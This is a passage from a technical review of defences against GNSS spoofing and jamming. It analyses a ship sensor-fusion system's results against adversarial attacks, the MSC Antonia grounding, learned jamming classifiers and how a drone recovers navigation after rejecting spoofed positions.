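Normally these estimates agreed to about 22 nanoseconds. During the attack they spread far apart, and their disagreement exceeded the alarm threshold of 110 nanoseconds about 17 minutes into the recording, four minutes before the error reached its full size. The check is stricter than RAIM because the position is fixed, so the false signals have to match the receiver's true location as well as each other. More precise false signals could still pass, and Baweja did not measure how often they would. A moving car could use this check only with an accurate position from another source, such as a LiDAR map.

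Other methods examine how a drift begins. In *Rejection of Smooth GPS Time Synchronization Attacks via Sparse Techniques*, Schmidt, Lee and colleagues (2021) monitor the clock's error, its rate of change and higher derivatives. A drift that starts suddenly barely changes the clock error at first but produces a spike in a higher derivative, which their software detects and removes. They tested this on recordings of spoofed signals. A smoother start produces a spike only in a still higher derivative, where noise makes it harder to detect.

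The most direct remedy is an oscillator that the satellites never correct. The attack does not change its time, so a drift of 11 nanoseconds a second would exceed the 50-nanosecond threshold for a rubidium oscillator within about five seconds. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to keep the drift below roughly 50 nanoseconds an hour, which could still add up to an error of 1.2 microseconds a day if the comparison restarted every hour. Keeping the same starting point for longer tightens the limit, until the oscillator's own drift becomes as large as the error it is meant to detect.

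## A ship's AI that cross-checks several inputs

The detectors described so far protect a device's estimate of its own position or time. A ship's software also has to work out which marks on the radar are vessels, how large they are and whether each one is really there. Much of this information comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, speed and course. International rules require one on every passenger ship and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. The broadcast position comes from the ship's own satellite receiver, so a spoofed ship also sends its false position to everyone nearby.

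Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, proposed a defence called Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR). It compares AIS, radar and camera data and lowers its confidence in any contact that the other inputs do not support. They tested it on recordings from an uncrewed boat, with the attacks added in software. DFCR checks the objects around a vessel but not the vessel's own position, which was wrong in the best-known recent accident.

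### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals on its way from Sudan to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. Nobody was hurt. Its AIS position had jumped widely beforehand and at one point put the ship about 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The ship was out of service for more than five weeks. Lloyd's List's *MSC ship sails through Bab el Mandeb for first time* dates its departure from Jeddah to 19 June.

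There is strong evidence that someone was spoofing satellite signals in the area. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that ships in the Red Sea had complained of several hours of interference the day before the grounding. Two tracking companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, blamed interference for the accident. Pole Star called it jamming, but described fake signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, which is spoofing.

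Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, then found the same false track in older data. On 21 January 2025, a bulk carrier and at least 11 other ships near Port Sudan had appeared to jump onto a straight line. Their false tracks matched the latitude of the MSC Antonia's to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre, so the same source probably produced both.

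It is less certain how the spoofing led to the grounding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause, and the attribution rests on tracking data rather than a published official investigation. Such data show what the ship's receiver reported but not how the crew responded. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, the ship appeared to the navigators to have jumped hundreds of miles south, and they became disoriented. A jump that large is hard to miss, so the spoofing may have caused harm much as jamming would, by leaving the crew without a usable position close to shoals.

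Raymaker and colleagues also searched for spoofing worldwide in about ten weeks of AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels. They found 31 persistent hotspots, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Their method flags positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and positions more than 5 kilometres from a Kalman filter's prediction. It would miss most slow drifts, so the true extent of spoofing is probably greater.

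### Three detectors and one shared image

Walter and colleagues collected their data off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024 with the USV Bauza, an uncrewed boat that operators usually control from shore. They recorded its radar, AIS and chart displays and its camera video. DFCR combines the radar, AIS and camera inputs into a single image and passes it to three small neural networks, all versions of the open-source object detector YOLOv8. One finds AIS contacts, another radar contacts and the third objects in the camera picture. For every contact, each network returns a box, a class such as "boat" and a confidence between 0 and 1.

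The software then has to work out which detections belong to the same object. Radar and AIS contacts share one map, but the camera shows the scene from the side. A homography, a 3-by-3 matrix $\mathbf{H}$ that maps one flat surface onto another, converts a map position $(x, y)$ into a place in the picture:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ w \end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{H} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

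The contact should appear at the pixel $(u/w,\; v/w)$. This works because the sea is nearly flat, but a small boat's pitch and roll change the camera's angle. DFCR therefore puts a bell curve around each expected position and accepts approximate matches.

Each contact goes through three checks:

1. Multisensor validation tests whether the other inputs show a matching contact where they should.
2. Position validation tests whether the matched contacts are close enough together.
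3. Metadata validation tests whether their properties agree, for example whether the size a ship broadcasts over AIS fits the size of its radar echo.

Walter and colleagues added the metadata check after they fooled a simpler version of the system. They had combined false AIS messages with a small object such as a buoy, which produces a real radar echo and a real camera image. For this check, a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, computes

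$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \operatorname{sgn}(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the features of the matched contacts, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$. A result of $+1$ means the match is plausible and $-1$ means it is anomalous. A supposed oil tanker with the radar echo of a buoy should come out as $-1$.

### The confidence score

DFCR does not delete suspicious contacts. It changes their confidence and shows the new value to the operator. Walter and colleagues present this value as a security metric:

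$$C^{\text{final}} = \min\left(\max\left(C^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \delta^{(k)} s^{(k)},\; 0\right),\; 1\right)$$

Here $C^{(0)}$ is the detector's original confidence, $s^{(k)}$ is $+1$ if the contact passes check $k$ and $-1$ if it fails, and $\delta^{(k)}$ is the size of the adjustment. The outer terms keep the result between 0 and 1. Developers choose the adjustments themselves, and Walter and colleagues give 0.3 as an example.

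Suppose all three adjustments are 0.3 and a detector reports a contact with a confidence of 0.75. The contact's score is 0 if it fails every check and 1 if it passes them all. The tanker made from a buoy and a false AIS message would pass the first two checks and fail the third, which gives $0.75 + 0.3 + 0.3 - 0.3 = 1.05$, capped at 1. The system would then assign the fake a higher confidence than the detector did.

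The study's pseudocode produces a different result because it limits the score after every check. The confidence rises to 1, stays there and then falls to 0.7, which is better but still only slightly below the original value. To stop this attack, a developer would have to make the metadata penalty much larger than the other adjustments. The score also depends so much on these choices that it is not a probability, and scores from differently tuned systems are not comparable.

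### What the loss figures measure

Walter and colleagues report their results as a loss, the gap between the confidence in a contact and the truth $y$, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. The headline figures use the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i - y_i)^2$$

A 35 per cent reduction in this loss does not mean the system stopped 35 per cent of attacks. Squaring also makes improvements look larger. If the confidence in a false contact falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, the squared loss falls by 44 per cent.

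The table shows the loss for the detectors alone and with DFCR. It also gives the average confidence, derived from the study's mean absolute errors. High confidence is good in the first row and bad in the others.

| Test | Loss, detectors alone | Loss, DFCR | Reduction | Average confidence, detectors alone | Average confidence, DFCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
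| Altered pixels | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial patches | 0.254 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0 | 100% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Without an attack, DFCR raised the average confidence in real contacts across 300 recorded scenes, but the range of losses also widened from 0.62 to 0.77. If the best-supported contact scored 1, the worst scored about 0.23, which is below the detectors' default cut-off of 0.3. Some real vessels therefore probably became harder to notice, which is a more serious error for collision avoidance than a false contact. The cause may have been a lack of AIS or a weak radar echo.

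The group also ran demonstrations at sea, where the boxes around matched contacts turned green on the display. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks* gives no separate success rates for these trials, so the evidence that DFCR works comes from the recorded scenes. An earlier study from Plymouth, *Adversarial AI testcases for maritime autonomous systems*, tried attacks on such systems outside the laboratory.

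### Altered pixels

In the first attack, Walter and colleagues changed pixels across the shared image until the radar and AIS detectors found contacts that did not exist. The search needed only the detectors' confidence scores, not knowledge of how they worked. In 100 scenes, DFCR cut the loss by 35 per cent, the headline figure. Average confidence in the false contacts fell by only 23 per cent, to 0.54, so a typical fake would still have appeared on the operator's screen.

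Compressing the image as a JPEG before detection was much simpler and worked better. Compression removes fine detail, including many adversarial changes. It cut the loss by 61 per cent, to 0.195, and the average confidence to 0.33. Adding random noise to the image made almost no difference.

Walter and colleagues object that compression can also erase small, distant vessels, that its results varied more from scene to scene, and that attackers can design changes that survive it. These concerns are reasonable, but they did not measure how many real vessels compression would have hidden. A ship could use both defences because they work at different stages. The researchers suggest such combinations but did not test one.

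### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern that makes a detector report something false. The patches in this test made the camera detector report objects that were not there. Walter and colleagues gave the attacker full access to that detector and left the radar and AIS data unchanged.

DFCR reduced the confidence in every false object to zero. For comparison, the team tried adversarial training, retraining the camera detector on examples that included 197 patches. This cut the loss by only 22 per cent and slightly reduced the detector's accuracy on normal images.

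The perfect score follows almost directly from the scoring rule. A false object in the camera picture had no match on radar or AIS, so it failed the checks, and the penalties were larger than its original confidence of about 0.5. The test shows that the rule works as designed when an attack affects one input, but not how the system would treat a real kayak that has no AIS and barely appears on radar.

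Patches can also hide a vessel or change its apparent class. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans* mentions that researchers manipulated a model trained to recognise a submarine into identifying it as something unrelated. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) studies printable hull patches that hide a small craft or make it look like a harmless type, and checks whether a vessel's motion fits its apparent class. Walter and colleagues expect DFCR to help here too, but they did not test this. If a patch hid a real boat from the camera, the rule could even reduce confidence in the boat's radar contact, because no camera detection would match it.

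### False AIS and radar contacts

In this study, "spoofing" means inserting false AIS or radar contacts, not forging satellite signals. Walter and colleagues added the contacts in software and ran 100 examples with one false contact, 100 with three and 100 with five.

The headline reduction of "up to 100 per cent" applies only to a single false contact. With three, the loss fell by 20 per cent and the average confidence in the fakes stayed at 0.69. With five, the loss fell by 29 per cent and the average confidence was 0.64. The team argues that extra contacts improve the defence by giving the checks more information. That fits the small improvement from three contacts to five, but not the sharp decline from one to three.

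A more likely explanation is that false contacts began to support each other. This cannot happen when a scene contains only one, but when it contains several, a false AIS contact may lie close enough to a false radar contact for the two to match, and DFCR then rewards both. Breaking the results down by whether the false contacts matched would settle the question, but the study does not do this.

### When one attack reaches every input

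Using different kinds of sensor helps because an attacker normally has to fool each one separately. If an attacker had an independent 50 per cent chance of fooling each of three inputs, the chance of fooling all three would be 12.5 per cent, but it would still be 50 per cent if one change altered all three.

DFCR loses some of this independence by putting all its inputs into one image. Radar, AIS and the camera work on different physical principles, but anyone who can alter the shared image can create matching contacts in more than one of them. This probably explains why altered pixels were so much harder to stop than patches. AIS data arrive as digital messages, so software could read positions directly from them instead of detecting symbols on a screen. That would remove one route for the attack and save computing time. DFCR took 0.28 seconds per scene on a laptop-class processor with a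 graphics card, compared with 0.10 seconds for the detectors alone, and Walter and colleagues warn that this could be a problem for edge systems.

Inputs can also share a weakness outside the computer. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) reports that about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman had trouble navigating in March 2026. It notes that ships use GPS both to find their position and to synchronise clocks and radar. A single physical object can also fool several sensors. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that deceived a car's camera and LiDAR together, and a 2024 attack that used one object against camera, LiDAR and radar.

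None of the attacks in the DFCR tests targeted the fusion rule or its final score. The pixel attack raised the radar and AIS detectors' confidence, and the patch attack targeted only the camera detector. An attacker who knew the rule would try to make contacts match in position and size, and each check the contacts passed would raise the system's confidence.

Size is the weakest of these obstacles because the sender chooses the dimensions in a ship's AIS message. A buoy that claims to be a small boat would be much harder to expose than one that claims to be a tanker. Walter and colleagues argue that faking a large ship convincingly would take an object of the same size, which would bring the attacker little benefit. That is a fair point about tankers, but a false small boat in a narrow channel could still make an autonomous vessel change course.

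Newer work has not filled this gap. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests fusion against an altered camera or an altered radar, but excludes attacks on both at once.

### The ship's own position

Comparing AIS with radar could also reveal that a ship's own position is wrong. Radar measures directly how far away another vessel is and in which direction. Software can calculate the same thing from AIS by subtracting the ship's own satellite position from the one the other vessel broadcasts. If the ship's receiver is wrong by $\mathbf{e}_{\text{own}}$ and the other vessel's by $\mathbf{e}_j$, the two results differ by

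$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{AIS},j} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{radar},j} = \mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_{\text{own}}$$

A false position from one neighbour displaces only that contact, but an error in the ship's own receiver shifts every AIS contact by the same amount in the same direction. If a spoofer shifts all the receivers in the area equally, the errors cancel and nothing looks wrong. A spoofer may instead give every receiver the same false position. Raymaker and colleagues found dozens of ships near Gaza and the eastern Mediterranean coast whose reported positions jumped to the same airport in Jordan. In that case, all the AIS contacts would appear on top of the ship, while the radar would still show them spread out.

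DFCR scores each contact separately and does not look for a shared shift across contacts. If its own vessel's position were false, it would probably lower the scores of many real AIS and radar contacts without identifying the cause. Walter and colleagues did not test this case.

Even a system that recognised the shared shift would need another source of position. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues, 2022) describes one for coastal waters. The software finds the shoreline in the radar image and matches it to the electronic chart to get an absolute position, much as a car matches laser scans to a stored map. It detected and isolated the false satellite position in data recorded at sea with simulated spoofing added. This check addresses the MSC Antonia's problem more directly than DFCR does, but it works only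 where the coast is within radar range.

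## A drone that loses or rejects satellite positions and flies on its other sensors

A small drone has no crew to take over when satellite positioning fails. It also rarely carries the kind of radar that lets a ship's software match the coastline to a chart. Suppose a quadrotor is flying a six-kilometre route at 10 metres per second with a satellite receiver, an IMU and a stereo camera. Jamming leaves it without satellite positions unless the receiver can recover the signal. If someone spoofs the receiver, the software has to detect this and stop using the receiver. Either attack may force the drone to fly on its camera and IMU for minutes, and its software must later judge whether satellite positions are safe to use again.

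### Recognising the kind of jamming

A receiver can sometimes remove jamming if it knows the type. A notch filter, which blocks one narrow band of frequencies, removes a steady tone, and switching off the input for a few microseconds at a time removes strong pulses. But a notch filter works poorly against a fast chirp, a signal that sweeps across a wide band. Soner, Aksoy and Halaçlı (2026), in *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms*, note that no single method works against every jammer, so the receiver needs to identify the type before it loses its lock on the satellites.

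Most classifiers first turn the received signal into a picture. Software cuts the stream of samples $r[n]$ into short overlapping stretches and computes how strong each frequency is in each stretch:

$$P[m,k] = \left|\sum_n r[n]\,w[n-mR]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\right|^2$$

The window $w$ selects a stretch of samples, and $R$ is the step from one stretch to the next. $N$ is the length of the transform, and $m$ and $k$ index the times and frequencies. In the spectrogram, with time running from left to right, a steady tone is a horizontal line, a chirp is a sloping line and a pulse is a vertical stripe. The satellite signals are weaker than the noise, so they hardly show. A neural network of the kind used for photographs then classifies the type of jamming.

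### Accuracy and jammer strength

Networks by Zhihan Zeng and colleagues show how much the result depends on the jammer's strength. In *GAC-KAN*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a very small network that distinguishes six types of jamming from ordinary noise. In *JSR-GFNet*, Zeng, Shu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate 21 types, some of which look alike in a spectrogram because spectrograms discard the signal's phase. Their network therefore also reads the raw samples, and gives them more weight when the jamming is strong. Both teams used only simulated signals.

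In *SPOC-Net*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested identification of mixtures of two or three types of jamming. They used cables to feed one receiver both live satellite signals from an antenna and generated jamming. They counted an answer as correct only if it named every type present.

The table gives the jammer's power relative to the receiver's noise. At 0 decibels the two are equal, and each additional 10 decibels means ten times the jammer power. The 21-type study instead measures jammer power relative to the satellite signal, which was about 28 decibels below the noise, so its values in the table are about 28 decibels lower than in the study.

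| Jammer power relative to noise | GAC-KAN, six types | JSR-GFNet, 21 types | SPOC-Net, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | about 80% | 47% (at −18 dB) | 17% |
| −10 dB | about 99% | 78% | 82% |
| 0 dB | over 99% | 95% (at +2 dB) | 99.5% |
| +10 dB | over 99% | 100% | 99.9% |

GAC-KAN's stated overall accuracy of 98.0 per cent is inconsistent with its 80 per cent accuracy at −20 decibels. The data had equal numbers of examples at eight strengths, so even if the network made no mistakes at the other seven, its average would be only about 97.5 per cent.

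The classifiers' poor accuracy on weak jamming matters less than poor accuracy on strong jamming would, because weak jamming generally does less harm. Jamming that resembles noise adds 1 per cent to the receiver's noise at −20 decibels, which would barely affect reception. At 0 decibels the noise doubles, and at +10 it is eleven times as high. A tone concentrated on one frequency can do more harm at the same power. Recognising a weak jammer would mainly give a drone flying towards it some warning.

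Mixtures are harder because a strong signal can hide a weak one. At −15 decibels, SPOC-Net completely identified 83 per cent of two-part mixtures but only 12 per cent of three-part ones. It missed types more often than it added false ones, so a receiver relying on it might remove the dominant jammer and still get no position.

Five basic types can form 31 combinations, so recording every mixture for training would take a lot of work. SPOC-Net was trained on recordings of single types and on mixtures computed from those recordings. On six combinations that were not in its training data, it was right 80.9 per cent of the time, against 62.1 per cent for the next best network. The comparison was not entirely equal, because SPOC-Net averaged its answer over four versions of each picture and the other networks used one.

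### New surroundings

*Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization* (Heublein, Feigl and colleagues, 2024) showed that a near-perfect classifier can do very badly when the room is arranged differently. The researchers put an antenna at one end of a large hall and a signal generator at the other, and recorded 42,592 snapshots of real radio signals, each lasting 10 microseconds. They then placed absorbing walls between the two in various arrangements.

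Their network classified the type of interference correctly in 99.88 per cent of snapshots when training and test data had the same characteristics, and in 96.15 per cent when properties such as bandwidth differed. When they trained it in one arrangement of the hall and tested it in another, accuracy dropped to 34 per cent for one pair of arrangements, the open hall and a heavily shielded one. Swapping the training and test data for that pair gave 97 per cent. Accuracy in a new place therefore depends on which signals the training data included, as well as on how different the place is.

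Only 576 of the snapshots contained no interference, so a program that always reported interference would have been right 98.6 per cent of the time. The dataset is therefore better suited to comparing types of jamming than to estimating false alarms.

In 2026, Soner and colleagues tested a much simpler classifier on part of the same dataset. They trained small decision trees on 200,000 simulated snapshots. The trees were 79.5 per cent accurate on simulated data and 79.9 per cent accurate on 259 recordings from the team's own equipment, so training on a good simulation of the hardware carried over well to real recordings. They were only 59.1 per cent accurate on about 3,500 of the German recordings. Soner and colleagues attribute the drop to snapshots with an eighth as many samples, weaker jamming, and many signals that change too slowly for the change to show in such a short snapshot.

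The trees take numerical features as input rather than an image. Some of these features come from a notch filter that tracks the strongest frequency without removing anything. Its frequency estimate stays flat for a tone, climbs steadily for a chirp and varies randomly for noise. A few numbers, such as the estimate's slope and variance, summarise that behaviour and take very little computation. Adding them to ordinary spectral measures raised accuracy on the simulated data from 75.5 to 79.5 per cent. The classifier recognised when there was no jamming 99.7 per cent of the time, so most of its errors were confusions between types of jamming.

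### Memory and power on board

GAC-KAN has about 129,000 learned parameters, which fill half a megabyte at four bytes each. The largest network in the same test fills 343 megabytes. But GAC-KAN took 7 milliseconds per snapshot on a desktop graphics card, while a network with a hundred times as many parameters took 0.3 milliseconds. Neither time shows how long a drone's own computer would need. *A Heterogeneous Neural Network Accelerator for End-to-End Multitask RF Signal Recognition* (2026) criticizes the field as a whole because researchers compete on accuracy, and many of their classifiers need a graphics card or several seconds per answer.

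Engineers can shrink a neural network in several ways. Pruning deletes connections that contribute little, distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, and quantisation stores each number in 8 bits instead of 32. *Dictionary-Based Contrastive Learning for GNSS Jamming Detection* (2025) reports that pruning and distillation together cut a jamming detector's memory use by about 75 per cent.

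Quantisation can reduce accuracy. In *GenAI for Energy-Efficient and Interference-Aware Compressed Sensing of GNSS Signals*, Wegner, Heublein and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-bit network on a Google Edge TPU, a small chip that draws 1.6 to 2.0 watts at full speed. The network compressed 177 measurements of recorded interference into six numbers, and a second network rebuilt the measurements from those six numbers. A separate classifier had an F2 score of 0.988 on the original data and 0.915 on the rebuilt data. F2 is similar to F1 but gives more weight to finding every real case.

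Two watts is a small load for a quadrotor, whose motors typically need a hundred or more. Computing time is probably scarcer, since the same processor may also have to handle the camera. Wegner and colleagues estimate that their chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to process 1 millisecond of raw signal. It can therefore examine only parts of the signal, which is enough to detect a jammer that stays on.

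### Signals designed to fool the classifier

Like image classifiers, radio classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, showed that small additions to a signal could make a network misjudge its modulation, the way it carries data, and that these additions were far more effective than ordinary jamming. But the attack assumed access to the data just before it entered the classifier. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, modelled what happens when the altered signal has to pass through a receiver first. Noise and small errors in timing and frequency weakened the attack considerably, though it still worked.

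Defences recover part of the accuracy lost to adversarial signals. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024), an undefended network's accuracy on one common modulation fell to 2 per cent under an adversarial signal weaker than the noise. A version trained with extra noise and allowed to reject inputs it did not recognise reached 31 per cent. On another modulation, the defence raised accuracy from 16 to 98 per cent.

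The test closest to satellite navigation was of fingerprinting, which identifies a satellite's transmitter by tiny peculiarities in its signal. *SATversary* (2025) reports that adversarial signals could stop such a system from recognising a genuine satellite, and that gradually poisoning its stored examples could make it accept an attacker's transmitter. The GNSS jamming classifiers described above were tested only against conventional jamming, so they might be less accurate against a jammer designed to fool them. Such a jammer would also have more freedom than the transmitter Flowers and colleagues studied, which had to keep its own message readable.

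Fooling a jamming classifier would do limited harm. A receiver that misclassifies the jamming applies the wrong filter and loses its position, as it would have without a classifier, but it can still detect strong jamming from the rise in received power. Fooling a spoofing detector is more serious, because the drone then keeps navigating by a false position.

### Rejecting a spoofed position

*Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a drone like the one in this example. An extended Kalman filter combines GPS, a stereo camera and an IMU, and a transformer receives the whole sequence of the filter's innovations. The transformer judges each innovation in light of the others, whereas a standard gate tests them one at a time.

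A transformer does this through attention. In the standard form, it computes three matrices from the sequence, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them as

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of each row of $Q$ and $K$. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and these weights set how much every other moment contributes to the judgement of this one. Ten small innovations on the same side can therefore count as evidence even if each is unremarkable. Wang and colleagues adapted the attention step to bring out the statistics of attacked readings.

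They had a good reason to replace fixed thresholds. The chi-squared gate assumes Gaussian noise, and a quadrotor's sensors and sharp manoeuvres often break that assumption. The tests used two models of a quadrotor, two kinds of non-Gaussian noise and two attacks, which makes eight combinations:

| Method | F1 over the eight combinations |
|---|---|
| Three threshold tests, including a CUSUM | 0.62–0.76 |
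| Three other learned detectors, given the same innovations | 0.72–0.87 |
| The transformer | 0.91–0.94 |

The transformer detected 93 to 97 per cent of the attacked readings, and 89 to 92 per cent of its alarms were correct. Some of the other learned detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The comparison is fairer than most in this field because all the learned methods received the same innovations.

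The paper does not give the size of the two attacks or how fast they grew, so its scores don't show whether the detector would catch a slow drift. It includes photographs of a real quadrotor and a device for launching attacks, but no results from flights with them.

After an alarm, the system excludes GPS and continues with the camera and the IMU. Wang and colleagues consider these sensors safer because they are inside the drone and less exposed to outside interference, although an attacker can sometimes mislead a camera too. Unlike a car, which can brake to a halt in its lane when it loses its position, a hovering quadrotor still has to measure its own motion to stay in place, and its battery keeps draining.

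### Errors that remain after the alarm

Excluding the receiver does not remove the position error it has already caused. If an alarm had come at the end of the undetected drift in Jung and colleagues' simulation, the drone would have been 39 metres from its estimated position when it began flying without satellites. The camera would soon correct an error in the estimated speed, but it cannot correct the starting position.

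Spoofing may also have corrupted the filter's estimates of sensor errors. The filter continually estimates the accelerometer's bias, a small constant error, by comparing measured motion with satellite positions. If spoofed positions imply a false acceleration, part of it can end up in the bias estimate and keep distorting the drone's estimated position after it stops using satellite positions.

One remedy is for the software to store the last minute of sensor data, so that it can return to its estimate from before the attack and recalculate the flight from there without GPS. An IMU that delivers six values 200 times a second produces less than a third of a megabyte a minute, so the data needs little storage. The software must also know when the attack began. Wang and colleagues' detector includes criteria for finding that moment, but they do not describe a recalculation.

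### How fast the IMU drifts

Because the software adds up acceleration twice to get position, a constant bias $b$ produces an error that grows with the square of the time:

$$\Delta x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. After ten minutes, the estimated speed is also wrong by 6 metres per second.

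Gyroscope errors grow even faster. The software uses the gyroscopes to work out which way is down, so that it can subtract gravity from the measured acceleration. If a gyroscope has a constant error $\omega$, the drone's estimated tilt becomes steadily more wrong and part of gravity looks like sideways motion. For small angles,

$$\Delta x \approx \tfrac{1}{6}\,g\,\omega\,t^3$$

A gyroscope error of 0.001 degrees per second puts the position off by about 6 metres after one minute and 6 kilometres after ten. Good calibration during normal flight reduces both errors but never removes them, and temperature and vibration can later change them. An IMU alone can bridge a few seconds of jamming well, but not the remaining minutes of this flight.

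### Slowing the drift with a camera

Visual odometry, which tracks motion from frame to frame, has an error that grows mainly with the distance flown. Suppose the error is 1 per cent of that distance, a round figure chosen for illustration. At 10 metres per second, the two methods then compare as follows:

| Time without GNSS | IMU alone, bias of 0.01 m/s² | Visual odometry, 1% error |
|---|---|---|
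| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 6 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 60 m |

The IMU is better than the camera for the first 20 seconds and far worse afterwards. Combining them works better than using either alone, because the camera lets the filter keep correcting the accelerometer's bias and the IMU tracks the drone's motion through sharp turns and blurred frames.

A stereo camera gets its sense of scale from the distance between its two lenses. A nearby point appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and the software converts that difference, the disparity $\delta$, into a distance:

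$$Z = \frac{fB}{\delta}, \qquad \Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\Delta\delta$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the lenses. With $f = 500$ and lenses 10 centimetres apart, an error of a quarter of a pixel makes a point 5 metres away uncertain by 12 centimetres. At 50 metres the uncertainty is 12.5 metres, a quarter of the distance. A drone flying that high gets little information about scale from its stereo camera and has to rely on the IMU or an altimeter. If its software overestimates the height above flat ground by 2 per cent, it also overestimates the distance flown by about 2 per cent.

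The drone needs to measure its heading accurately as well as its distance, because a heading error of 1° puts it 17 metres to the side after a kilometre. Wang and colleagues accept that visual odometry drifts and that long flights need GPS to correct the drift.

### Bounding the drift with a map

For a drone over land, the most widely available absolute position reference is a stored set of aerial images. The software uses the drone's estimated position to select part of this imagery, converts the camera picture to a view from straight above, and searches the selected part for the best match. The filter then treats the matched location as a position measurement.

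If a match is accurate to 3 metres and the drone finds one every 500 metres, visual odometry with a 1 per cent error adds at most 5 metres of error before the next match. The total error stays at about 8 metres or less, however long the flight lasts.

A drone is unlikely to match the centimetre-level errors that Wan and colleagues' car achieved with LiDAR and a map alone, because the drone's camera is farther from the objects in view and the drone's map is usually coarser.

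Delay makes matching harder because the drone's position becomes more uncertain, so the software has to search a larger area. When the uncertainty grows from 10 metres to 60, the area becomes 36 times as large and may contain several similar roofs or road junctions. A wrong match is dangerous because the filter could accept it and assign high confidence to a wrong position. Fields, forest, snow and open water may have no distinctive features, and a map made in summer can fail in winter. It therefore makes sense to start matching as soon as the alarm sounds and to require several matches that agree with the measured motion.

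### Trusting satellites again

The receiver eventually reports a plausible position again, and the drone must decide whether to trust it. This is difficult because a true position and a false one can look the same. Wang and colleagues state that their system reactivates a sensor once it is secure, but they don't say how the system determines this, and they don't test it.

Suppose the drone has flown for ten minutes on visual odometry and is 60 metres off. A genuine satellite position now disagrees with its estimate by 60 metres, as a spoofed one might have earlier. If the filter's standard deviation has also grown to 60 metres and the receiver's is 3, the usual 95 per cent gate accepts any position within about 118 metres of the estimate. The filter then moves its estimate almost all the way to the accepted position. The gate therefore offers the least protection when the drone is most likely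 to meet a spoofer.

A signal that returns after jamming may also be false, because attackers sometimes jam a receiver so that it loses the real satellites and locks on to false ones, as in the phone experiments that Argo and colleagues reviewed. A drone should therefore be as careful with a signal that returns after jamming as with one it has rejected for spoofing.

The software can start by monitoring the receiver's output without using it to navigate. Over one minute, visual odometry with a 1 per cent error is wrong by about 6 metres, so a satellite position that moves 20 metres more than the odometry measured is clearly suspect. This comparison cannot detect a constant offset in the satellite position. Authenticated Galileo messages would add some assurance, though they do not protect the signal's travel time.

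A map match can prevent most of the remaining error that a spoofed position could introduce. If it reduces the filter's standard deviation from 60 metres to 3 before the filter uses satellite positions again, the gate accepts a difference of only about 8 metres between the satellite and filter positions, and one reading can move the estimate by at most 4 metres. Averaging ten separate comparisons gives a tighter check. If map and satellite errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3 metres, the average difference should stay within about 2.6 metres, though a slightly misplaced map would widen that limit.

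Once the receiver has passed its checks, the filter can give its positions a large variance and reduce that variance over the next minute. This also avoids a 60-metre correction in one step, which would suddenly change the direction to the target and could send the drone into a sharp turn near an obstacle. The waiting period before the drone accepts the receiver again should be longer than the time needed to raise an alarm. Otherwise, an attacker could repeatedly stop, wait for the drone to accept the receiver and add a little more error.

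A drone without a map, a beacon or any other absolute reference cannot complete these checks. It can confirm that the satellite position moves as the drone does, but not that the position was correct to begin with. Over open ground, it may be reasonable to accept the position and keep a wide margin. Near buildings or people, landing under camera control is safer.

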